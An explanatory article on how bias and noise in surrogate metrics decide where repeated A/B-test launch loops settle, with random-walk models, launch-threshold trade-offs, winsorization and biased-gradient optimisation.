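# How bias and noise in a surrogate metric determine where repeated optimisation settles

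## What a surrogate metric is, and how bias differs from noise

A surrogate metric, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one they want to improve. Online companies use surrogates in A/B tests, which they run all year round. An engineer proposes a change to a product, such as a new way of ranking the posts in a feed. The company gives the changed version to one random group of users and the current version to another, waits a week or two, and compares the groups on a short-term metric such as clicks per user. If the changed version scores high enough, everybody gets it, and the next proposal builds on it.

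Large platforms repeat this loop very often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. According to the paper, a platform with more than ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to 100,000 tests a year, or more. A test typically lasts three days to three months, but the companies care about outcomes over quarters or years. In the workshop's standard case, a company has seven days of clicks, likes and comments after changing a ranking algorithm, and wants to know how many people will use the service daily six months later.

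AI agents now run parts of the loop. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company NetEase in which language-model agents propose changes to a recommender, write the code, and train and score the result. The score combines offline measures of clicks and watch time. A controller keeps a change if it raises the score by at least a fixed amount without harming certain protected metrics too much, and each kept change becomes the baseline for the next trial. Over several months the system completed 1,586 evaluations and kept about 4% of the changes in one feed and 5% in the other. Engineers still choose which candidates go on to live tests. The controller could adjust its threshold for random variation between runs, but this option was turned off, so a change that scored well by chance could become the baseline for later trials.

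Training a language model by reward follows the same kind of loop. The model produces answers, a checker scores them, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the adjusted model produces the next batch. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the training objective is also a stand-in for the developers' true goal. All these loops eventually settle, and errors in the score help determine where.

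### The basic terms

Suppose a company wants to decide how many notifications a week its app should send. (The example and its figures are invented.) The *true objective*, the quantity the company wants to improve, is the share of users who are still active after six months. The surrogate metric is the share who open the app during a one-week test.

Companies often cannot measure the true objective before a decision is due. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), such outcomes may need 30, 60 or 90 days to mature. Even when the objective is available in time, changes in it can be hard to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, writes from Netflix that a subscription service can see at the end of a test whether members stayed, but that most product changes affect this so little that only very large tests detect the effect. Large tests do not always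 solve the problem. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group, and finds that the least reliably measured metric was the true objective, profit over the test and the following four weeks. Medicine has the same difficulty. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give the example of CD4 white-blood-cell counts, which clinical researchers use as a surrogate for death from AIDS.

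*Noise* is error that varies between measurements and averages to zero. In one test, random assignment might put more keen users in the group that gets extra notifications; in a repeat, it might put fewer there. The *standard error*, σ, is the typical size of this noise. If the company ran the same test many times and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the standard error would be 0.5 points. Using four times as many users in each test would halve it.

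*Bias* is error that remains no matter how often the company repeats the test. Suppose an extra notification makes people open the app this week but mute it next month. Every one-week test then overrates extra notifications, and testing on a hundred million users instead of ten thousand doesn't reduce the error.

The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of a real effect divided by the standard error of its measurement. A true gain of 0.2 points, measured with a standard error of 0.5, has a ratio of 0.4, so a single test will usually not detect it.

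The *launch threshold*, c, is the number of standard errors that a change's estimated effect must exceed before the company adopts it. With c = 1.64 and a standard error of 0.5 points, the company launches a change when its estimated effect exceeds 0.82 points. A change with no effect passes about 5% of the time by chance.

The *limiting distribution* is the long-run spread of states the system visits once its starting point no longer matters. After many hundreds of tests, the app might drift between three and five notifications a week, whether it began at one or twenty.

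### The error of a single measurement

Statisticians usually judge an estimate by its mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The error of an estimate is its average error (the bias) plus a fluctuation around that average (the noise). Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the fluctuation squared, and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the fluctuation does. The average squared fluctuation is the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The mean squared error is therefore the bias squared plus the variance.

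Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so a biased estimate can have a smaller error than an unbiased one. Suppose a change truly raises spending by $2 per user. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of $3 has a mean squared error of 0 + 9 = 9. An estimate that averages $1, with a standard error of $1, has a mean squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. The second estimate is typically much closer to the truth, even though it is $1 too low on average.

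The biased estimate also leads to better decisions here. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 1, compared with two thirds for the unbiased estimate. With a launch threshold of 1.64, the company would adopt this good change about one time in four using the biased estimate, and about one time in six using the unbiased one.

### Buying precision with bias

Winsorization is a common way to make this trade. The analyst picks a ceiling and replaces every larger value with it. With a ceiling of $1,000, a customer who spent $50,000 enters the average as $1,000.

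Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, explain why eBay wanted such a metric. In a two-week sample of ten million customers, 89% of those who bought anything spent less than $200. The top 1% spent between $1,250 and a couple of hundred thousand dollars, and accounted for 28% of all spending. A test result therefore depends heavily on which group those few people land in. Wang and Burke drew a thousand pairs of random groups, each with two million customers, and treated both groups in a pair identically. The apparent effects still had a standard deviation of 3.75%. A real change would have needed to raise spending by about 7.5% to stand out, and most changes raise it by far less.

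A ceiling removes most of this scatter, but it also removes real money from the calculation, which causes the bias. Wang and Burke chose the ceiling that minimised the mean squared error in simulations, and found that the best ceiling rises as the test gets larger. The decomposition predicts this, since more customers reduce the variance but do not change the bias. How the ceiling is applied also matters. When they capped each group at its own 99th percentile, 79 of 500 comparisons between identical groups were significant at a level where chance alone should produce about 50. With a shared ceiling, the number fell to 46.

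Short-term surrogates involve a similar trade-off, but they also give an answer sooner. To assess the loss of accuracy, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data with direct measurements at day 63, using early values of the long-term outcome as the surrogate. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes that would have been launched based on the 63-day measurements, the surrogate identified only 65% to 79%. These figures are compatible only if most tests led to no launch on either measure, so those tests account for much of the 95% agreement.

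How much bias is worth accepting depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe choosing a proxy as a form of bias-variance trade-off, in which low noise matters most in small tests and close alignment with the long-term outcome becomes more important as tests get larger.

### The same bias in every decision

So far, accepting some bias looks worthwhile for a single measurement. But if the company repeats the test of the $2 change and averages the results, the noise shrinks while the bias stays the same. After eight repetitions, the two methods have the same mean squared error. After a hundred, the unbiased method's error has fallen to 0.09, while the biased method's is 1.01 and can never fall below 1.

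Bias is also a concern in a loop of launches, even though the loop doesn't average repeated tests. Noise differs from one test to the next, so a later launch has a fair chance of correcting a mistaken one, whereas a bias can push every decision the same way. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, Ting and Hung (2025) observe that experimenters are running out of ways to reduce variance without adding bias, and ask whether bias is ever acceptable when it can accumulate. To answer this, they model the loop as a random walk with a pull towards the best setting.

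There is some evidence that a more accurate estimate need not lead to better launch decisions, even when each decision is considered separately. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials*, compared 28 estimation methods on 556 trials of changes to Amazon's supply chain. The method with the lowest mean squared error combined 0.5% winsorization with a statistical adjustment for differences between the units in the trial. That method did comparatively poorly on regret, the value that a company loses by launching bad changes and passing over good ones. The plain difference between group averages, without winsorization, had the lowest regret. The regret figures are approximate because the true effects in these trials are unknown, and Parikh and colleagues scored each method against a noisy estimate from held-out data. They also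 treated every trial as a separate decision, so the study doesn't show how errors accumulate over repeated launches.

The best-known warning about repeated use of a surrogate is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits this wording to Strathern. The economist Charles Goodhart's own 1975 remark was about monetary policy, and said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term Goodhart effect for cases where optimisation itself causes the relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. A participant in the platforms' workshop gave an example. In past tests, engagement at seven days correlated with engagement at sixty. A team that notices this could start sending notifications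 every seven days, which raises seven-day engagement for reasons that have little to do with why people used to stay.

Not every bias makes a loop settle in the wrong place like this. An estimate that is $1 too low adds the same amount to the mean squared error whatever the cause, but over many decisions the cause matters a great deal. Some biases shrink every measured effect towards zero, which statisticians call *attenuation*. If one-week tests pick up only half the true effect of each change, helpful and harmful changes can still be told apart, and the number of notifications that looks best is the best. Ting and Hung count winsorization among these biases, because the same ceiling applies to both groups. That classification fits some cases only roughly, because a change that pleases ordinary customers but drives away a few very large ones can raise capped spending while total spending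 falls.

Other biases move the optimum. App opens during the test week might peak at seven notifications while six-month retention peaks at three. Up to three, an extra notification improves both, so the surrogate is a good guide. Between three and seven, an extra notification increases app opens but reduces retention, and a bigger test only makes the company more confident in launching the change.

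Short-run and long-run effects sometimes point in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues recount that when Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and agreed that the published literature probably overstates how common they are because they make interesting reading. They expected reversals mainly from changes to content quality, aggressive efforts to get revenue from players in games, and pricing.

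## Where repeated noisy measurement leaves a system when the metric is unbiased

A company that can measure its true objective without bias will still not settle exactly at the best version of its product, because noise leads it to launch some harmful changes and reject many good ones. Far from the optimum, good launches greatly outnumber harmful ones. As the product improves, the remaining gains get smaller and harder to detect, until the harm from bad launches cancels the benefit of good ones. Ting and Hung, who work at Meta, calculated how far from the optimum this happens and how many tests it takes to get there.

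### A random walk made of launches

Take a product with one adjustable setting, such as the weight that a feed's ranking formula gives to recent posts. Let x be the number of notches between the current setting and the best one, so that the optimum is at x = 0. Most smooth curves look like a parabola near their peak, and Ting and Hung assume that

true objective = optimum − r x²/2

The curvature, r, measures how steeply the objective falls as the setting moves away from its best value.

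In each round an engineer proposes moving the setting one notch, up or down with equal probability. If the setting is x notches too high, lowering it one notch improves the objective by about r x, and raising it one notch worsens the objective by about the same amount. (The exact gain is r x − r/2 and the exact loss is r x + r/2, but the model's launch probabilities omit the small r/2 term.) The company tests the proposal, with standard error σ, and launches it if the estimated effect exceeds cσ.

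Divided by σ, the estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its centre is r x/σ for the good proposal and −r x/σ for the bad one. Write Φ̄(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Then

chance of launching the good proposal = Φ̄(c − r x/σ)

chance of launching the bad proposal = Φ̄(c + r x/σ)

A change with no effect would pass with probability Φ̄(c), which is α. When the true effects are small compared with the noise, we can approximate Φ̄ near c by a straight line. Its slope is −φ(c), where φ is the standard normal density, so the good proposal passes with probability about α + φ(c) r x/σ and the bad one with probability about α − φ(c) r x/σ.

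Each kind of proposal comes up half the time, so the average movement per test is half the difference between these chances, in the direction of the optimum:

average movement per test = −θx, where θ = r φ(c)/σ

The setting also moves at random. It shifts by one notch, up or down, in a fraction α of the tests. The square of each shift is 1, so the variance of the movement per test is approximately α.

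Ting and Hung then treat the long series of small moves as continuous in time:

dX = −θX dt + √α dW

Here dW stands for purely random increments whose variance equals the time elapsed. This is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that is pulled back to a centre more strongly the further away it is.

### How fast it settles, and how widely it spreads

The process has an exact solution. If the setting starts x₀ notches from the optimum, then after t tests it follows a normal distribution with

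mean = x₀ e^(−θt)

variance = (α/2θ)(1 − e^(−2θt))

Each test adds α to the variance, while the pull removes a fraction 2θ of the variance that has built up. The variance stops growing when these two amounts are equal, which happens at α/(2θ). The limiting distribution is normal, with mean 0 and this variance.

The mean is where the company wants it. On average the setting is right, as one would hope with an unbiased metric. But at any given moment the product has one particular setting, usually somewhat too high or too low, and errors in both directions cost something. The expected objective after t tests is

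optimum − (r/2) [x₀² e^(−2θt) + (α/2θ)(1 − e^(−2θt))]

The first term in the brackets is what remains of the starting error, and the second is the error that noisy launches have introduced. In the long run only the second remains. Substituting for θ gives the optimality gap:

gap = rα/(4θ) = (σ/4) × α/φ(c)

The average loss does not depend on the curvature of the objective. With a flatter objective the setting drifts further from the optimum, but an error of a given size causes a smaller loss, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

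Doubling the noise σ halves θ, so the company needs twice as many tests to make the same progress. It also doubles the final gap, which more tests at the same σ will not close.

### A worked example

As an illustration, let r = 0.01, σ = 1 and c = 1.645, and let the setting start 30 notches from its best value. The objective then starts 4.5 standard errors below its maximum, where the standard error is that of one test.

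At this distance from the optimum, a good proposal has a true effect of about 0.3 standard errors. The company launches about 8.9% of the good proposals and 2.6% of the bad ones. In the first hundred tests, it would test about fifty of each, launch four or five good changes and one bad one, and end up about three notches closer to the optimum.

The rate θ is about 0.00103, so the average distance from the optimum takes about 970 tests (1/θ) to fall by 63%, from 30 notches to 11. In the long run the setting has a standard deviation of 4.9 notches around the optimum, and the gap is 0.12. Five notches from the optimum, the company launches 5.5% of good proposals and 4.5% of bad ones, which is only slightly better than choosing proposals at random.

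The company would have trouble noticing that progress had stopped. It would still launch about 50 changes per thousand tests, all with statistically significant measured gains, averaging about 2.06 standard errors. The measured gains would add up to about 103 units, while the true gains would add up to about zero.

This is an extreme case of the winner's curse: changes that win a test tend to have been lucky, so their estimated effects are too high. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, point out that running more tests does not remove this bias, which disappears only as each test gets larger. At Netflix, they dealt with it by using some of the users in each past test to choose the winner and the rest to measure its effect. They used this method to compare launch rules on 123 past tests, and Netflix adopted a new rule that raised the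 estimated total gain by 33%.

### Loose and strict thresholds

Raising the launch threshold c weakens the pull, because φ(c) falls, and reduces the random movement, because α falls. The table shows the base example with three thresholds.

| Threshold c | Chance α that a useless change passes | Tests for the average distance to fall by 63% | Long-run standard deviation (notches) | Shortfall after 500 tests | Shortfall after 2,000 tests | Final gap |
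|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 259 | 7.2 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 970 | 4.9 | 1.68 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 22,600 | 3.9 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 0.08 |

The loose threshold is far ahead after 500 tests. The 5% threshold overtakes it after about 1,700. The strictest threshold has the best final state, but it needs about 52,000 tests to overtake the 5% threshold.

A stricter threshold improves the final state because α falls faster than φ(c). Between c = 0.25 and c = 1.645, α falls by a factor of eight and φ(c) by a factor of 3.7. The ratio α/φ(c), known as the Mills ratio, is close to 1/c when c is large, so the gap keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. But the wait grows much faster than the gap shrinks. Raising c from 3 to 6 would cut the gap roughly in half, to 0.04, and increase the number of tests from 22,600 to about 16 billion. Halving σ has the same effect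 on the gap and also speeds up the approach, but it requires four times as many users in each test.

Ting and Hung conclude that a company should use a loose threshold while the product is immature and a stricter one, with more precise tests, as it matures. In the example, a thousand tests at c = 0.25 followed by a thousand at c = 1.645 leave an expected shortfall of 0.14. Using either threshold for all 2,000 tests leaves a larger expected shortfall.

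The model also gives the threshold that is best at each distance, if the aim is the largest expected gain from the next test. The pull improves the objective by rθx² per test on average. Random movement costs rα/2, because a step away from the optimum loses slightly more than a step towards it gains. The difference between the two is largest when

c = σ/(2 r x²)

In the example, this is 0.06 at 30 notches, 0.5 at 10 notches and 1.65 at 5.5 notches. The usual 5% threshold is therefore right only at 5.5 notches and too strict at greater distances.

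### The advice to relax thresholds

Several economists and statisticians had already argued that companies set their thresholds too high. In their models, a company chooses which ideas to launch from a pool, rather than walking towards an optimum. It knows from past tests how the true effects of such ideas are distributed, and wants the largest total gain from the ideas it launches. It should therefore launch an idea whenever the expected true effect, given the test result, is positive, whether or not the result is statistically significant.

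If true effects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the rule turns into a threshold. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, show that the company should launch when the estimate exceeds

c = −mσ/s²

standard errors. If the average idea has no effect, the best threshold is zero. If the average idea is harmful, the company should ask for more evidence, especially when its tests are noisy or its ideas are all much alike.

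Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, applied this reasoning to Netflix. For a test with five million users in one of the company's programmes, the best one-sided p-value threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. The one-sided p-value is the chance that a useless change would score at least as well as the one tested, so the threshold is α. In their simulations, requiring p < 0.05 could lose nearly 80% of the achievable gains, depending on the number of users and ideas. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, had found a best one-sided threshold of 0.45 for single tests at eBay.

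This advice agrees with Ting and Hung's for a single decision when effects are small compared with the noise. In their model, the proposals available at distance x have an average effect of −r/2 and a standard deviation of about r x. Putting these values into the formula of Azevedo and colleagues gives σ/(2 r x²), the same threshold as before. The two approaches differ over repeated decisions. Sudijono and colleagues describe a one-shot optimisation, with ideas that come from a fixed distribution. In the random walk, each success makes the next one smaller, so this standard deviation shrinks and the best threshold rises. Sudijono and colleagues make a related point, that most ideas for an already optimised product should have small effects and that old tests therefore become a poorer guide. A company that kept using its early tests to set the threshold would set it too low.

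A mature product does not always need a strict threshold. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) puts the best threshold for Microsoft's search engine Bing at only 0.47 standard errors, a p-value of 32%, if launching costs nothing. The true effects of changes to Bing have fat tails, meaning that most changes do almost nothing but a few do a great deal. A loose threshold works well there because it lets through the occasional large success. If the effects followed a normal distribution with the same mean and scale, the formula above would give a threshold of 2.24. In Ting and Hung's model, every proposal moves the setting by one notch, so there are no large successes to miss and the case for a strict threshold is stronger than it would be for a product like Bing.

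Launch costs can also reverse the advice, because new features need maintenance and complicate later work. In the Bing calculation, a cost equivalent to a 0.01% improvement in the metric raises the threshold from 0.47 to 2.39, well above the conventional 1.645. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) similarly finds, in simulations where 70% of changes have no effect, that the loosest rules are best only when launching a useless change is free. Once a launch costs more than a few per cent of a typical real effect, rules that require evidence do better.

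Netflix's numbers are less sensitive. Sudijono and colleagues calculated what would justify p < 0.05 there. Each launch would have to cost about nine times the size of the average effect, which they very roughly equate to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. Alternatively, the company would have to weigh losses about sixty times as heavily as gains. They consider such costs realistic for only some ideas. Goldberg and Johndrow suggest that repeated attempts may also explain the convention. At eBay, engineers often modified a failed idea and tested it again, which gave it several chances to pass by luck. Allowing for this could lower the threshold for each attempt from 0.45 to about 0.05.

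Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, argue that a company should try many ideas in small tests when a few rare ideas produce most of the gains. In an earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), they examine Bing, where the average test had about 20 million users, and estimate that a test with one million users would capture 75% of the value of one with 20 million. They also estimate that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18%, provided the extra ideas were as good as the existing ones.

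Under Ting and Hung's formulas, small tests are also better early on, even without fat tails. Suppose a company replaces each test with four tests of a quarter the size. The standard error doubles, so each test achieves half as much, but there are four times as many. The product therefore improves twice as fast, but its final gap is also twice as large. Smaller tests also need a stricter threshold rather than a looser one, according to the draft's calculations for Bing and both formulas for c.

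Some automated systems already use a threshold that is in effect zero. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop that improves the prompt of a conversational AI system by testing up to three new versions on real users. Each test lasts about 48 hours, long enough to see whether people return the next day. The loop excludes versions that do worse on offline checks for safety or sycophancy, then adopts the remaining version with the largest positive result. If three candidates had no real effect and all four groups were the same size, at least one candidate would still beat the current prompt three times out of four. A threshold of zero makes sense while there are large gains to find. But in the base example, even with only one candidate at a time, keeping it permanently leaves a gap of 0.31, more than twice the gap left by the 5% threshold.

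### What the model assumes

Ting and Hung's results depend on effects being small compared with the noise, which seems realistic for large platforms. The 2019 analysis of Bing used a scale of 0.0030% for true effects and a standard error of 0.0224%, so the typical effect was about an eighth of a standard error. The approximation becomes less accurate far from the optimum. The small-effect formula gives a threshold of 0.25 as 3.7 times as fast as one of 1.645, but at 100 notches in the base example it is only 2.6 times as fast, because good changes there are large enough to pass the stricter test fairly often. Ting and Hung's illustration starts at 100, and they report that the 5% threshold takes about twice as long as a 40% one.

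The model has only one setting, while real products have many. If the settings don't interact, their gaps add up. Twenty settings like the one in the example would have a combined gap of 2.4, and the company would need twenty times as many tests to bring them all close to their best values.

All steps have the same size in the model, but larger steps would speed up the approach without changing the limiting distribution, as long as their effects remained small compared with the noise. Suppose every proposal moved the setting by three notches instead of one. Each good proposal would be three times as easy to detect and would move the setting three times as far, so the approach would be nine times as fast. The variance of the random movement would also be nine times as large, so the limiting distribution would stay the same.

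Two further assumptions are that the objective is a symmetrical parabola and that the noise is the same at every setting. Under these assumptions, the limiting distribution is centred on the optimum. Without them, repeated optimisation can settle away from the optimum even when the metric is unbiased.

Finally, the model assumes that the launch rule doesn't affect the proposals or the noise, but in a real company it can change both. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, studies product teams at Amazon whose rewards depend on the measured gains of their launches. These teams benefit from noise because a lucky result counts as much as a real improvement. In Kessler's model, this encourages them to run many imprecise tests of unambitious ideas. The incentive gets stronger as testing becomes cheaper, for example through AI.

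In 2024 the owners of one part of Amazon's service began shrinking each estimate towards the average, shrinking noisier estimates more, and also changed their launch criteria. The number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical standard error by more than 30%. True effects varied more, which suggests that the ideas tested were bolder, and the signal-to-noise ratio more than doubled. Launches fell by more than half, yet Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%. A part of the service that kept the old scoring showed no such changes. Because the scoring and the launch criteria changed together, it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed, and the estimate of how much true effects vary on the main metric is imprecise.

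## Two kinds of bias: one changes the speed, the other moves the resting place

Some errors in a metric have no effect on a loop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. In an A/B test, this error cancels because both groups' averages contain it. An error affects the loop only if it changes the measured difference between one setting and the next.

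Ting and Hung study two kinds of bias. Attenuation affects how fast the system settles and how widely it spreads around its centre, but doesn't move the centre. A bias in the objective moves the metric's peak, and the centre moves with it.

### When every effect shrinks by the same factor

Take the setting that is x notches too high, and suppose a new metric divides every true effect by a and the standard error by b. A good proposal, truly worth about r x, now appears on average to be worth r x/a, with a standard error of σ/b. The launch rule compares each estimate with its own standard error, so

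chance of launching the good proposal = Φ̄(c − (r x/a)/(σ/b)) = Φ̄(c − γ r x/σ), where γ = b/a

The two factors enter only through their ratio, γ, which is the gain in signal-to-noise ratio. The bad proposal passes with probability Φ̄(c + γ r x/σ). A useless change still passes with probability α, because zero divided by a is still zero. The pull towards the optimum therefore becomes γ times as strong, while the random movement stays the same:

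rate of approach = γθ

long-run variance = α/(2γθ)

gap = rα/(4γθ)

Whenever γ is above 1, the system settles faster and ends closer to the optimum, even though every estimate is biased. Suppose the metric halves all effects and cuts the standard error to a quarter, so that γ = 2. In the base example, the average distance then falls by 63% in 485 tests instead of 970, and the final gap is 0.06 instead of 0.12. To get the same improvement from the unbiased metric, the company would need four times as many users in every test.

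This result depends on the threshold being measured in standard errors. Under a rule like NetEase's, which requires a fixed gain, halving every measured effect is equivalent to doubling the required gain. A company that weighs each gain against the cost of maintaining a feature also needs to know the gain's actual size.

Short tests often give the right direction for an effect but the wrong size. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Pandora, the music service, in which the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At Pinterest, a notification badge at first raised daily users by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. A loop that only adjusts the number of adverts can tolerate such an error, provided the same factor applies to increases and reductions. A loop that tests adverts and badges against one threshold would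 apply too strict a standard to the adverts and too lenient a standard to the badges.

A bias that enlarges effects can be equally harmless. In *When Does Interference Matter?*, Johari, Li and colleagues (2024) model a marketplace with a limited number of listings, such as holiday homes. If every customer received a change that encourages booking, the extra bookings would use up listings and hold the total down. In a test, both groups choose from the same remaining listings, so the difference between them overstates the gain. Unbiased estimates are possible, but their variance grows exponentially with the size of the marketplace. Johari and colleagues conclude that in a large marketplace, the ordinary, biased comparison will detect real effects more often than an unbiased estimate, with no more false positives than the threshold allows.

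Their proof requires the change to push booking rates in the same direction however many listings are left. A ride-hailing scheme that lowers prices when drivers are plentiful and raises them when drivers are scarce would not meet this requirement. For changes of this type, their numerical examples show that the biased comparison can do arbitrarily worse than an unbiased one. They analyse single decisions, but a similar condition matters in a loop, because the danger comes from errors that can make a harmful change look helpful.

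### When a spending cap is attenuation

As Parikh and colleagues describe it, winsorization makes the test estimate the effect on the capped population instead of the real one. For one type of change, capping only attenuates the effect, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Suppose a change makes all customers spend 1% more. The metric counts the whole increase from customers below the ceiling and none of the increase from those above it. Zaidi, Reimherr and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefit of Blocking for Online Experiments with Skewed Data*, express this as

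share of the effect lost ≈ spending by customers above the ceiling / total spending

In the eBay sample, a cap that affected only the top 1% of buyers would hide about 28% of a uniform percentage gain, because those buyers account for about 28% of spending. The cap would still raise the signal-to-noise ratio if it reduced the standard error by more than 28%, which is easy to achieve in data with such extreme values.

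Wang and Burke simulated tests with five million customers and true gains of 0.5%, 1% and 2.2%. The capped estimates were too low by about 0.21, 0.43 and 0.70 percentage points, or 42%, 43% and 32% of the true gain. The proportional shrinkage was nearly the same for the two smaller gains and less for the largest, probably because Wang and Burke set higher ceilings for larger effects.

However, the share of the effect that the cap hides can vary widely with the type of change. Zaidi and colleagues at Meta simulated a population of businesses in which the largest 1% hold 40% of the total. When a change added the same absolute amount to every business, the cap hid almost none of the effect and cut the standard error from 0.154 to 0.029, so the signal-to-noise ratio rose about fivefold. When only the largest 10% of businesses benefited, the cap hid 56% of the effect, but the standard error fell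 by a factor of six, so the signal-to-noise ratio still rose to more than two and a half times its uncapped value.

A smaller standard error does not help if the signal shrinks even more. In the same simulation, Zaidi and colleagues divided the businesses into twenty groups by size and gave the most weight to the groups with the most precise estimates. The standard error fell to 0.001, but the two groups with the largest businesses received only about one ten-thousandth of the weight, and 99.9% of the effect disappeared.

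### When a cap moves the optimum

Zaidi and colleagues also simulated a change that helps small businesses and harms large ones, with an average effect of exactly zero. The capped metric left out part of the harm, so it showed an average gain of 0.012, or 0.44 standard errors. With a launch threshold of 1.645 standard errors, this change would pass about 11% of the time, compared with 5% for a change that has no effect. If the harm to large businesses were slightly greater, the true average effect would be negative, but the capped metric would still show an average gain.

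An analyst could easily miss the problem in any one test, because the capped metric's 95% confidence intervals still contained the true effect 93% of the time. But a loop that tests changes of this type will err in the same direction each time.

For a product with one adjustable setting, the cap moves the resting place only if the customers above and below the ceiling prefer different settings. As an illustration, suppose that ordinary customers' spending peaks four notches above the best overall setting, that the largest customers' spending peaks four notches below it, and that both curves are equally steep. Total spending then peaks at zero. If the cap hides a share h of every change in the largest customers' spending, capped spending peaks at

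μ = 4h/(2 − h)

If the cap hides half of the large customers' response, the peak moves by 1.3 notches, and if it hides all of it, by four. If both groups' spending peaked at the same setting, capped spending would peak there too, and the cap would only attenuate the measured response, however much it hid.

Zaidi and colleagues reduce the distortion by grouping businesses by size before the test and giving each group its own ceiling. In their simulation, this lowered the share lost from a change that benefits only large businesses from 56% to 16%, and the false gain from 0.012 to 0.002. It also made the standard error about twice as large. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed about the same as with a single ceiling for changes that benefit only large businesses, but halved for changes that add the same amount everywhere.

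### A surrogate that peaks in the wrong place

Many surrogates peak at a different point from the true goal. Facebook's feed includes terms that lower the ranking of clickbait and of pages that exist mainly to show adverts. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the company removed some of these terms for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years it was less active than other users. A loop that used one-month activity to set the weight of these terms would tend to set the weight too low.

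Ting and Hung represent such a surrogate as a second parabola:

surrogate = its maximum − r′(x − μ)²/2

The surrogate's offset, μ, is the distance from the true optimum to the surrogate's optimum. The surrogate has its own curvature r′ and standard error σ′, so its gain in signal-to-noise ratio is

γ = (r′/σ′)/(r/σ)

Lowering the setting by one notch now changes the measured metric by about r′(x − μ), where it used to change it by r x. The launch probabilities therefore depend on γ r(x − μ)/σ, and

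average movement per test = −γθ(x − μ)

The distance from μ follows the same equation as the distance from the true optimum did in the unbiased case, with γθ in place of θ. It starts at x₀ − μ and shrinks exponentially. After t tests the setting has

mean = μ + (x₀ − μ) e^(−γθt)

variance = (α/2γθ)(1 − e^(−2γθt))

In the long run it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance α/(2γθ). The true objective depends on the squared distance from zero, and the average squared distance is the squared mean plus the variance. The final gap is therefore

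gap = (r/2) [μ² + α/(2γθ)]

This is the familiar split into squared bias and variance, applied to the state of the product instead of a single estimate. The surrogate's precision affects only the variance.

The theory of stochastic gradient descent contains a similar division. This is the standard method for training machine-learning models, and it moves a model's parameters in small steps along a noisy estimate of the slope. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, allow the estimate to have a bias whose square is at most

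m × (true slope)² + ζ²

If ζ is zero and m is below 1, the bias shrinks to zero with the slope, and the method still reaches the optimum. It may need 1/(1 − m) times as many steps, or 1/(1 − m)² times as many when noise is the main obstacle. If ζ is positive, some bias can remain where the true slope is zero, so the method may only get within a certain distance of the optimum. For the parabola, an offset of μ adds a constant rμ to the slope if the two curvatures are equal. Ajalloeian and Stich's bound then limits the loss from bias to (rμ)²/(2r) = rμ²/2, which is the first term of the gap.

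Taking smaller steps reduces the effect of noise but not this loss. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes* (2026) reports an experiment that added errors with a non-zero average to every step. The slope stopped shrinking at a level that depended on the size of this bias, and taking smaller steps did not remove the remaining slope.

The system also always comes to rest somewhere, because the parabola's slope keeps growing with distance from the optimum and eventually outweighs any constant error. In an example from Ajalloeian and Stich, the slope never exceeds 1, so a constant bias of 2 carries the method away from the optimum forever.

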